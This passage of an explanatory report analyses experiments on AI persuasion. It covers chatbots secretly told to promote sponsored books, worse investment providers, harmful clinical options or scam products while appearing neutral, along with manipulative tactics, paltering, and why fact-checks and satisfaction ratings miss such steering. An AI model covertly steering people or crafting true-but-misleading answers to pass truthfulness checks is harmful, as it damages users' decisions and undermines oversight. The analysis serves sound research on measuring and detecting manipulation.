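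About one in nine people reported bias even in the search condition, and they were right about the books hardly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The share who reported bias under concealed persuasion, 14.6%, was not significantly higher. Someone counting only these reports could therefore not have distinguished the concealed chatbot from an ordinary search engine, although the chatbot nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices.

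The score probably understates what people knew in the labelled condition. They had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and the labels showed which ones, yet 60% reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may have seen them but not considered a labelled advertisement to be bias.

### How the chatbots promoted the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' techniques into eleven strategies, six that make a book sound more attractive and five that make it sound less attractive. Three language models labelled the book descriptions in all 1,207 persuasion conversations, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. On a test sample, their labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

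The next table gives the share of sponsored descriptions that used a strategy minus the share of other descriptions that did.

| Strategy | Chat persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's own tastes | +65 points | +33 points |
| Adding caveats or warnings | −55 points | −38 points |
| Describing the book in a flat, minimal way | −42 points | −8 points |

In the chat persuasion condition, the chatbots also used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. In the chat placement condition, the chatbots described sponsored and other books in almost the same language, so they didn't favour sponsored books in their descriptions unless instructed to.

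Salvi and colleagues used a regression to see which chatbot strategies were associated with sponsored choices. Caveats had the strongest association. When a chatbot added caveats to all the other books and to none of the sponsored ones, the participant was 20.9 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both kinds alike. The figure was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the other books and 11.8 points for linking sponsored books to the participant's tastes. Superlatives had no clear association, probably because nearly every conversation contained them, which left little variation to analyse.

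Playing down the alternatives may therefore work better than praising the sponsored book. But the strategies were not randomised, so a chatbot may have played down the alternatives because a participant had already shown interest in the sponsored book, and that participant might have chosen it anyway. Differences in strategy account for 57% of the gap between chat persuasion and concealed persuasion, and adding measures of language such as word count raises the share to over 90%, but these percentages have the same weakness. Researchers could test the effect of caveats by randomly telling some chatbots not to use them.

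### The persuasion rate

Average effects are hard to compare between experiments with different baselines. If 20% of people would choose the target option anyway, a message can raise that share by up to 80 percentage points, but if 90% would, it can add only 10. The persuasion rate corrects for this by measuring what share of the people who would not otherwise choose the target option do so because of the message. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in a study of how Fox News affected voting.

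If everyone in the treated group gets the message and nobody in the control arm does,

persuasion rate = (share choosing the target with the message − share without it) / (1 − share without it)

When only some people get the message, DellaVigna and Kaplan also divide by the difference in exposure between the groups. Suppose an employer offers the pension chatbot to a random half of its staff, and 50% of those employees open it. If 50% of the employees offered the chatbot choose plan A, against 40% in the control group, the effect per person reached is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20, and the persuasion rate is 0.20/0.60, or 33%.

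Salvi and colleagues use the term "Persuasion Rate" for something else, namely the plain share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share was 61.2% in the chat persuasion condition, but it includes people who would have picked a sponsored book without any persuasion. With search placement as the control arm, DellaVigna and Kaplan's measure gives

(61.2 − 22.4) / (100 − 22.4) = 38.8/77.6 = 50%

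and with chat placement as the control arm it gives

(61.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 34.4/73.2 = 47%

| Condition | Persuasion rate against search placement | Persuasion rate against chat placement |
|---|---|---|
| Chat persuasion | 50% | 47% |
| Labelled persuasion | 43% | 39% |
| Concealed persuasion | 24% | 19% |

The 50% is the effect of replacing the search engine with a persuasive chatbot, while the 47% isolates the instruction to persuade.

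Like the average effect, the persuasion rate is a net figure, so it understates how many people the chatbot won over to sponsored books if it put others off them. The rate also becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If 90% choose the target without the message and 92% with it, the persuasion rate is 20%, but a chance error of one point in the 92% would change it to 10% or 30%.

### One chatbot, two persuasion rates

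In the bookshop trial, the search engine and the neutral chatbot gave similar results, so the choice of control arm made little difference. It matters more in the investment advice experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a trial in which about 3,700 participants built savings plans and picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a small commission on each contribution and kept 9% of the savings at the end. The other charged three times the commission but kept only 3% at the end. Which provider was better depended on the size of the contributions. A coin flip determined which one the chatbot, based on GPT-5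 mini, would promote. It was instructed to steer people subtly and never admit that it favoured a provider. The model was able to identify the better provider, and did so in 99% of 1,000 neutral test runs.

| Advice | Chose the better provider | Chose the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% |
| Chatbot promoting the better provider | 87% | 13% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse provider | 34% | 66% |

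The chatbot that promoted the worse provider had a persuasion rate of (66 − 36)/(100 − 36), or 47%, compared with no advice. Its rate was (66 − 13)/(100 − 13), or 61%, compared with the chatbot that promoted the better provider. The higher figure includes people who would have chosen the worse provider on their own but the better one with good advice.

The chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 30 percentage points when it promoted the worse provider and raised it by 23 points when it promoted the better one. The average effect was therefore larger when it misled people, but the persuasion rate was higher when it promoted the better provider. Only 36% of people were going to choose wrongly, so a 23-point gain means the chatbot persuaded 64% of them. It was apparently easier to talk people out of a mistake than into one, perhaps because there were better arguments for the better provider.

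In another version, participants read that the chatbot was their bank's assistant and that another participant, who played the bank, would earn money depending on their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% of participants chose correctly, compared with 34% without the disclosure. The disclosure, like the labels in the bookshop, gave people little protection. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that transparency is not enough and that AI providers should have to monitor and audit their systems' advice.

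Human advisors persuaded fewer investors to choose the worse provider than the bank's chatbot did. The advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they promoted, and investors knew this. When the human promoted the worse provider, 49% of investors still chose correctly, a persuasion rate of 23% relative to no advice. The chatbot's rate was 45%. A language model rated the chatbot's messages as more persuasive than the humans' (6.2 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale), and Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage to better arguments. The human advisors were ordinary participants, so professional salespeople might have done better.

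### Physicians with a hostile assistant

The effect also occurs in experts. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries, all working in neurocritical care, decided on diagnoses and treatments for anonymised cases from their field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards harmful options and the other towards correct ones. A panel of experts had determined which options were harmful and which were correct.

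Physicians made the harmful decision 2% of the time with the model that promoted correct options and 49% of the time with the one that promoted harmful options. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the model that promoted harmful options, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering.

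The persuasion rate is (49 − 2)/(100 − 2), or 48%, but again this compares two models that steered physicians in opposite directions. Physicians working alone might have made the harmful decision more than 2% of the time, in which case the hostile model caused fewer than 47 extra harmful decisions per 100. The measured effect on correct decisions probably depends even more on the comparison, because the helpful model may have raised the share of correct decisions a good deal.

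### A neutral advisor that helps

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of the experiment that the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published in September 2026. The control group had a neutral advisor. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop, while others had to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and a critical boss. Each situation came with four options, and the researchers had designed one to be best and the other three to be harmful.

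Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, exchanged at least ten messages with one of three advisors based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral advisor was told to help them find the most suitable option. The second advisor had a hidden target among the harmful options. It was told that it would earn 100 points if the person ended up preferring the target, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one, and that it should keep appearing neutral. The third advisor had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

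| | Neutral advisor | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: called the advisor helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
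| Emotional: called the advisor helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

The 28.3% figure for the neutral advisor in the financial situations includes switches from one harmful option to another. The hidden goal raised this figure by 33 points. Even if each participant's three decisions were counted as one observation, the 95% interval for the increase would be roughly 12 to 54 points.

The tactics made no reliable difference to how often people moved to a harmful option, much as in the Google DeepMind study of covert goals. They may have made the advisor a little less pleasant, though. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people whose advisor used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose advisor had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral advisor. Most people still called both misaligned advisors helpful, so an operator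 relying on satisfaction ratings would probably not have noticed much wrong.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the published version also reports a shift of up to 20 points in the emotional situations, in addition to the shift of up to 38 points in the financial ones. The hidden goal also multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior options by roughly 5 to 8. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users into making bad decisions* (2026) mistakenly reported this as people choosing unfavourable options five to eight times more often. Odds are the share who choose an option divided by the share who don't. If 30% choose it at first, the odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying them by 5 gives 2.14, which is a share of 2.14/3.14, or 68%, so people choose the option a little over twice as often.

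A neutral advisor is also different from no advisor. In the financial situations, the average rating of the best option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after a conversation with the neutral advisor and fell from 6.4 to 5.8 after one with the advisor that had a hidden goal but no tactics. The difference between these changes is 1.6 points, of which 1.0 comes from the improvement in the neutral group. Much of the gap may therefore reflect help that people with the hidden-goal advisor didn't get, rather than a push away from what they already preferred. The push seems to matter more for the hidden target, whose average rating rose by 1.5 points with the hidden-goal advisor and by only 0.2 with the neutral one. A third group that rated the options twice without an advisor would separate the help from the push.

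### How much of the effect came from false statements

In the fitness tracker situation, the hidden target was a product that does not exist. Sabour and colleagues modelled it on online scams, with no reviews, a 40% discount for early buyers, and pre-orders only through the supplier's website. An advisor that recommends such a product seems to be telling people something false.

But the advisor may not have needed to lie. It received the same description as the participant, which listed a ten-day battery and good iPhone compatibility but did not disclose that the tracker was fake. An advisor that repeated these features would pass a truthfulness check based on the information it had, but fail one based on whether the tracker existed. The best option had only a seven-day battery and worked best with Android phones, so the advisor could have argued for the fake tracker on both features without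 contradicting the description.

Promoting the other financial targets required even less falsehood. In the clothes shop situation, for example, the target was a shop whose description mentioned a monthly fee and a three-month minimum commitment. An advisor could promote it by talking about the discounts and faster delivery and leaving out the fee.

The emotional situations provide better evidence because their targets were ways of coping, such as stepping back from a problem or venting anger at a friend. These can be bad ideas, but they aren't products that might not exist. The advisor with tactics labeled each reply with the tactic it was using, and it chose "fabricate information" in 1.9% of replies in the emotional situations and 3.9% in the financial ones. Conversations averaged about eleven turns, so at most about 20% of the emotional conversations can have contained a reply with this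 label. People in the emotional situations moved to a harmful option 28.7 points more often than with the neutral advisor, so fabrication under this label could not explain the whole difference, even if every such reply had changed somebody's mind.

However, the label is only a rough guide, because nobody checked the advisor's replies against the facts, and tactics with other labels, such as false urgency, can also involve false statements. The advisor also had to appear neutral when it wasn't. If a participant had asked whether it preferred an option, an answer that kept up this appearance would have been false, even if everything it said about the options was true.

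The bookshop experiment has a similar gap. The chatbots in the chat persuasion condition made demonstrably false claims only about 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, a difference probably too small to explain much of the chatbots' effect. But they made plausible claims that the catalogue neither confirmed nor contradicted, such as praise from critics, 43 points more often. The chatbots may have invented some of these claims.

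A hidden-goal trial could measure how much false statements contribute to the advisor's influence by adding one more group. The advisor in this group would have the same target and the same points, but could state only facts from the option descriptions, and software would block any reply that broke this rule. Comparing this group with the neutral advisor's group would show the effect of choosing and arranging true statements, and comparing it with the unrestricted advisor's group would show how much the freedom to say false or unsupported things adds.

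## Whether changed opinions become changed actions

Signing a form, paying money or keeping up a new habit requires more of a participant than moving a slider on a rating scale, so an advisor that changes people's ratings may not change what they do. Outcomes can be ranked by how much they require, as shown here for an advisor that favours plan A.

| Outcome | Pension example | How a trial can measure it |
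|---|---|---|
| Rating | An employee rates plan A 80 out of 100 | A slider before and after the advice |
| Stated intention | The employee says they will join plan A | A question after the conversation |
| Commitment | The employee signs the form | A petition or a request for an appointment |
| Money | The employee pays in £50 from the next salary | A chance to give up part of a bonus |
| Later behaviour | The employee is still paying in a year later | A follow-up survey or payroll records |

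The choice between a book and a dollar in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop trial belongs on the money rung.

Ratings are the outcome most open to demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. If half of the employees who talked to the chatbot add 10 points out of politeness, the average rating rises by 5 points even though nobody has changed their mind. A control group removes this error only if its members feel the same pressure, and people who chatted about an unrelated topic probably don't. Politeness should influence employees less when acting on it would cost them £50 a month.

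But demand effects aren't the only reason an effect on one rung may not appear on the next. Suppose employees sign the form once they rate plan A above 80. A chatbot that moves ten employees from 30 to 50 raises their average rating by 20 points, but nobody signs. A chatbot that moves ten others from 78 to 82 raises theirs by only 4 points, and all ten sign. An advisor can also change actions without changing opinions, for example by telling an employee who already prefers plan A where to find the form. And an employee who has signed may still have no money to pay in.

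### Chatbots compared with one-sided cards

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs, commitments and money together. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, chosen at random, then read six cards favouring one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. One version of the model had this covert goal and instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The other also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The study tests what the model can do when given a goal, and Google DeepMind (2026) notes that it tests safeguards separately.

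The commitment and money outcomes differed by domain. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser about the investment plan they had just made, and stake an extra bonus on it. In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a short trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only in the debriefing.

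The next table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. The odds ratios in brackets compare each chatbot with the cards.

| | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
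| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
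| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

"Strengthened belief" applies to people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. "Changed sides" applies to people who leaned the other way, and counts those who crossed the midpoint.

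In policy and finance, both chatbots changed beliefs significantly more often than the cards did, but the effects on actions were smaller. The increases in donations and in requests for a financial adviser may be due to chance. In health, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on what people did.

The measured effect is smaller on actions than on beliefs partly because each belief figure covers only some of the participants, while the action figures cover everyone. In the policy experiments, the share of opponents who changed sides was 18 percentage points higher with the chatbot with tactics than with the cards, but opponents were less than half of the participants. If nobody who started on the promoted side left it, 77% of this chatbot's users ended up there, compared with 69% of the people who read the cards. About half of the card readers on the promoted side signed its petition. At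 that rate, an 8-point rise in the share of supporters would raise the share who signed by 4 points, and the actual increase was 7. This is consistent with new supporters signing at least as readily as old ones, although the chatbot may also have prompted people who had agreed all along to sign.

The 10-point increase in staked bonuses is harder to interpret, because participants could stake the bonus only on their own final plan, and the measure seems to count every stake, whichever fund the plan favoured. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to act on their plans, possibly including plans that went against its advice.

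All of these effects are measured against reading one-sided text on cards, so they depend heavily on the quality of the cards. Someone who would otherwise have read nothing might be influenced more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet among people who already leaned its way, the chatbot with tactics strengthened the beliefs of 59% in health and only 49% in finance. Finance ranks higher in their comparison because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% in health but only 17% in finance. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others, so the cards may not explain the whole difference.

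In the study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants made commitments and gave up money more often, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool the chatbot users with the card readers, so they don't measure the chatbot's effect in each country. The results would look the same if Indian participants were simply more willing to donate after reading anything.

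### Counting manipulative tactics

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate. But the two chatbots' results differed by at most about 4 percentage points on any policy outcome.

Results for individual tactics were also inconsistent. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it promoted, while those whose chatbot maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media were more likely to change their beliefs. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since the chatbot may have used fear when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct the correlations for the number of combinations they tested.

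The counts are uncertain. The language model that identified the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies.

Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In finance, the chatbot with tactics strengthened beliefs more often than the other version (49% against 42%), and in health it got more people to change sides (55% against 41%). The finding about frequency may therefore not hold in finance or health.

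### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Effects don't always shrink when the outcome measured is an action rather than an opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as protecting trees and electoral reform. They counted only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website and completed the signature. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect.

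An exploratory analysis suggests why. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. These supporters resemble the employees who rate plan A at 78 and need only a small push. A trial that measured only ratings would have missed most of the chatbots' effect on supporters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared different models and instructions. In the second experiment, chatbots that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but they raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Across chatbot versions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was just 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other.

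Those correlations are imprecise because the first experiment had only 15 versions and the second only 8. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for opinions to predict. The results show that the advisor that changes opinions most need not be the one that changes actions most, but they don't establish that the two kinds of effect are unrelated.

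### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people's opinions of AI and human advice differed far more than their donations did. Participants rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than human advice, but the gap was only 0.27 standard deviations when they rated how much the advice had changed their minds. They donated about 0.1 standard deviations less with the AI than with a human advisor, a difference that may be due to chance.

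A rating of how convincing advice is doesn't measure influence, because people can find advice convincing when it agrees with them. The AI advisors affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. None of the AI advisors openly challenged the plan, and only 3% of the human ones did.

Small groups are another possible reason the trial found no difference in donations. Each group had about 130 to 150 people making a decision, and the comparison between AI advice and no advice had a standard error of about £2.90. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £8 (2.8 standard errors), which is more than a quarter of the average donation without advice. It could easily have missed a smaller effect.

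Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference between AI advice and no advice predicted the data 2.4 times as well as the alternative, which is weak evidence. The hypothesis of no difference between AI and human advice predicted the data 5.2 times as well as its alternative. The evidence that AI and human advisors had similar effects is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the AI had no effect.

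Participants may also have had firm preferences. The amount they planned to give before the conversation accounts for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. But talking to someone who agrees with a preference does little to test how firm it is.

Perhaps the most important explanation is that the advisor had no side to argue for. Its instructions consisted of a description of the decision and a request to stay on topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because giving away pennies from a guaranteed bonus is easier than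 giving up a share of a possible £97 prize. Still, Maier and colleagues' result is better evidence about ordinary advice than about what an AI could do if someone set it a goal.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

An average effect can also hide an advisor's influence, because opposite shifts cancel out. Suppose half of a group plan to donate £20 and the other half £60. One advisor recommends £40 to everyone, and people move halfway towards it. Another reinforces each person's existing inclination, so the less generous give £10 less and the more generous £10 more. In both cases, the average donation stays at £40.

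| | People who planned £20 | People who planned £60 | Average donation | Average change, ignoring direction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | £20 | £60 | £40 | £0 | £20 |
| Recommends £40 to all | £30 | £50 | £40 | £10 | £10 |
| Encourages each plan | £10 | £70 | £40 | £10 | £30 |

The average effect is zero for both advisors, although each of them changed every single donation by £10.

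Researchers can detect such shifts in three ways. They can average the size of the changes, ignoring direction, provided that the control group also answers twice. They can estimate the effect separately for people with low and high first preferences, which also requires first preferences from the control group. Or they can compare how widely the final decisions spread in each group. This last method needs no first preferences, but it would miss an advisor that made people with low and high first preferences swap positions.

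Maier and colleagues asked their control group only for a final decision, so the trial can't show how much more advised participants changed their decisions than people who simply reconsidered. Advice may have shifted participants in opposite directions, but large shifts of this kind are less likely because the advisors tended to agree with people. Only 5 of the 294 advised participants changed their donation by more than £50, though a few such changes can still affect the average. The two largest cuts after AI advice lowered the AI-advised group's average by £1.17, a quarter of the £4.60 gap between it and the group without advice.

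The Google DeepMind health experiments are a clearer example of how averaging over different versions of an advisor can hide its influence, just as averaging over people can. Of the people who initially preferred the other supplement, 55% changed sides after talking to the chatbot that used the tactics, 41% after talking to the one that didn't, and 46% after reading the cards. The difference between the two chatbots is far too large to be due to chance, although the 41% alone isn't significantly below the result for the cards. Pooling the chatbots gives 48%, which would suggest that talking to a chatbot made almost no difference.

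### Weeks and months later

People may regret or forget a decision they made at the end of a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, also reports three trials on political opinions. Among the 2,782 participants who rated their opinions a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). About four and a half months after the donation trial, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. But the first donation had already gone to the charity, so a decision can matter even if the influence behind it fades.

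Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were real changes of opinion. The 11 points that disappeared could also have been real changes that faded, or could partly have come from participants being polite.

For a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. About 95% of participants returned for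 the follow-up, so dropouts can't explain much of the difference.

Like an agreement rate, the 75.6% includes people who would have done the same without the advice. Subtracting the control group's 59.5% doesn't fix this, because that group was reporting on different advice, about their hobbies. To measure influence, researchers would have to ask both groups about the same actions, such as whether they went for walks or applied for a new job. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated how much they did.

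The trial by Luettgau and colleagues includes one cleaner comparison. They randomly gave some of the chatbots personal information about the participant, including the participant's answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share of participants who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Both groups got the same general kind of advice, so the difference is more likely to reflect how persuasive or useful the advice was.

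People didn't seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice even when it was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have serious consequences. Participants also reported following advice more often when it was more surprising. This hints that the advice influenced what they did, since people are less likely to have already planned something that surprises them, but Luettgau and colleagues didn't randomise how surprising the advice was.

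The advice doesn't seem to have made people happier. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups no longer differed detectably. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Since everybody talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Good career advice could also take longer than three weeks to improve well-being.

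Luettgau and colleagues checked whether the averages hid harm to some participants. In every group, about 6–8% crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety on short questionnaires, or got noticeably worse. The similar rates make it unlikely that personal advice harmed many people while helping others. But harm from bad advice would have been hard to find, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message.

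A single conversation also can't show how asking a chatbot for advice every day affects someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a survey, or one with no personal information. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on the repeated conversations than on personalisation. The experiment can separate the effects of personalisation from those of time. But because all three groups talked to an AI every day, it can't separate the effect of five days of AI advice from that of thinking about one's relationships for five days.

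## What truthfulness checks catch and what they miss

A truthfulness check can be done with only the advisor's words, so software can check every answer a chatbot gives. Measuring influence requires a group of people who make decisions.

Most checks split an answer into single claims and verify each one. FActScore, one of the methods reviewed in *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), reports the share of claims that a reliable source supports. Suppose the pension chatbot writes that plan A charges 0.3% a year, has returned 7% a year over the past decade and comes with a tax rebate. If it made up only the rebate, two of its three claims are true and it scores 67%. Without the rebate claim it would score 100%, even if it never mentioned plan B's guarantee, because the score covers only the claims it makes.

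Other checks test whether a model asserts something it holds false. MASK, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases), first elicits a model's beliefs and then looks for contradictions when the model is under pressure to lie. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, express the difference between mistakes and lies as two probabilities:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(correct answer)

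P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer, given a reason to lie)

A model that answers 95% of questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 40% when it plays a salesperson, has a hallucination rate of 5% and a lying rate of 60%. The 60% can include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the lying rate works best as a measure on questions the model nearly always gets right when asked plainly.

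A fact-check and a check for lying can disagree. A chatbot that learned last year's fee and quotes it in good faith fails the fact-check, but it isn't lying. A chatbot can also pass the fact-check while lying, if it wrongly believes plan A is closed to new members and says it is open to make the sale.

### How true statements steer

Giannouris and colleagues measured what else changes when a model has something to promote. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model versions summarised each set of facts twice, once as a neutral helper and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The researchers never instructed the models to mislead anyone.

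The last column of this table gives the average change from the neutral summary to the institution's summary.

| Route | Pension example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mentions A's low fees but not B's guarantee | Coverage of favourable facts, relative to unfavourable ones, rose by 0.6 points |
| Emphasis | Spends three sentences on A's returns and four words on B's guarantee | The share of text about favourable facts rose by about 3 points |
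| Order | Starts with A's returns and ends with B's guarantee | The favourable fact came first in 11 points more of the pairs |
| Specificity | Writes "some charges" instead of "0.3% a year" | The summaries lost 1.6 points more of the numbers |
| Framing | Writes "just 0.3% a year" | The framing score rose by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 |

A rise of 0.2 in the framing score is equivalent to one statement in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. Framing shifted significantly in all twelve versions, and order shifted in eleven. But the versions included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral summaries, so a check for omissions would have found almost nothing.

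Omission probably matters more in ordinary conversations. A model summarising only six short facts has little need to drop any, but a chatbot discussing pensions from memory has to leave out nearly everything it could say. The coding agent in the farm trial, for example, mostly left out arguments for the other side.

The slant was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. But these results describe only the texts, and a summary that puts the good news first may not change what anyone decides.

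### Paltering

Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an employee asks whether plan A is safe, and the chatbot answers that the plan has not had a losing year since 2015. That may be true, but it wrongly suggests that the plan is protected against losses.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how much influence an advisor keeps when it has to stick to the truth. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o, which argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The model was allowed to lie in one experiment with 814 people, and was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another with 818.

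| | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to be truthful | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be truthful cut its influence in favour of conspiracy theories by about 60%. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect it had when it could lie.

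The remaining false claims could explain some of the rise in belief. But when the truthful model was told to promote the theory, belief still rose by 5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, so paltering (misleading people with true statements) probably accounts for much of the rise. Costello and colleagues distinguish between local truth, which is the truth of each claim, and global truth, which is the truth of the conclusion the claims support. A fact-checker who tests claims one by one measures only local truth.

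Some training methods may make paltering more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined an assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It estimated how strongly each of four misleading techniques was associated with worse outcomes from people's decisions. The estimate for paltering went from −0.49 before the training to −0.89 after it, which made it the most harmful of the four. Before the training, unverified claims had been about as harmful as paltering. These are regression estimates, so other differences between the conversations may account for part of the change.

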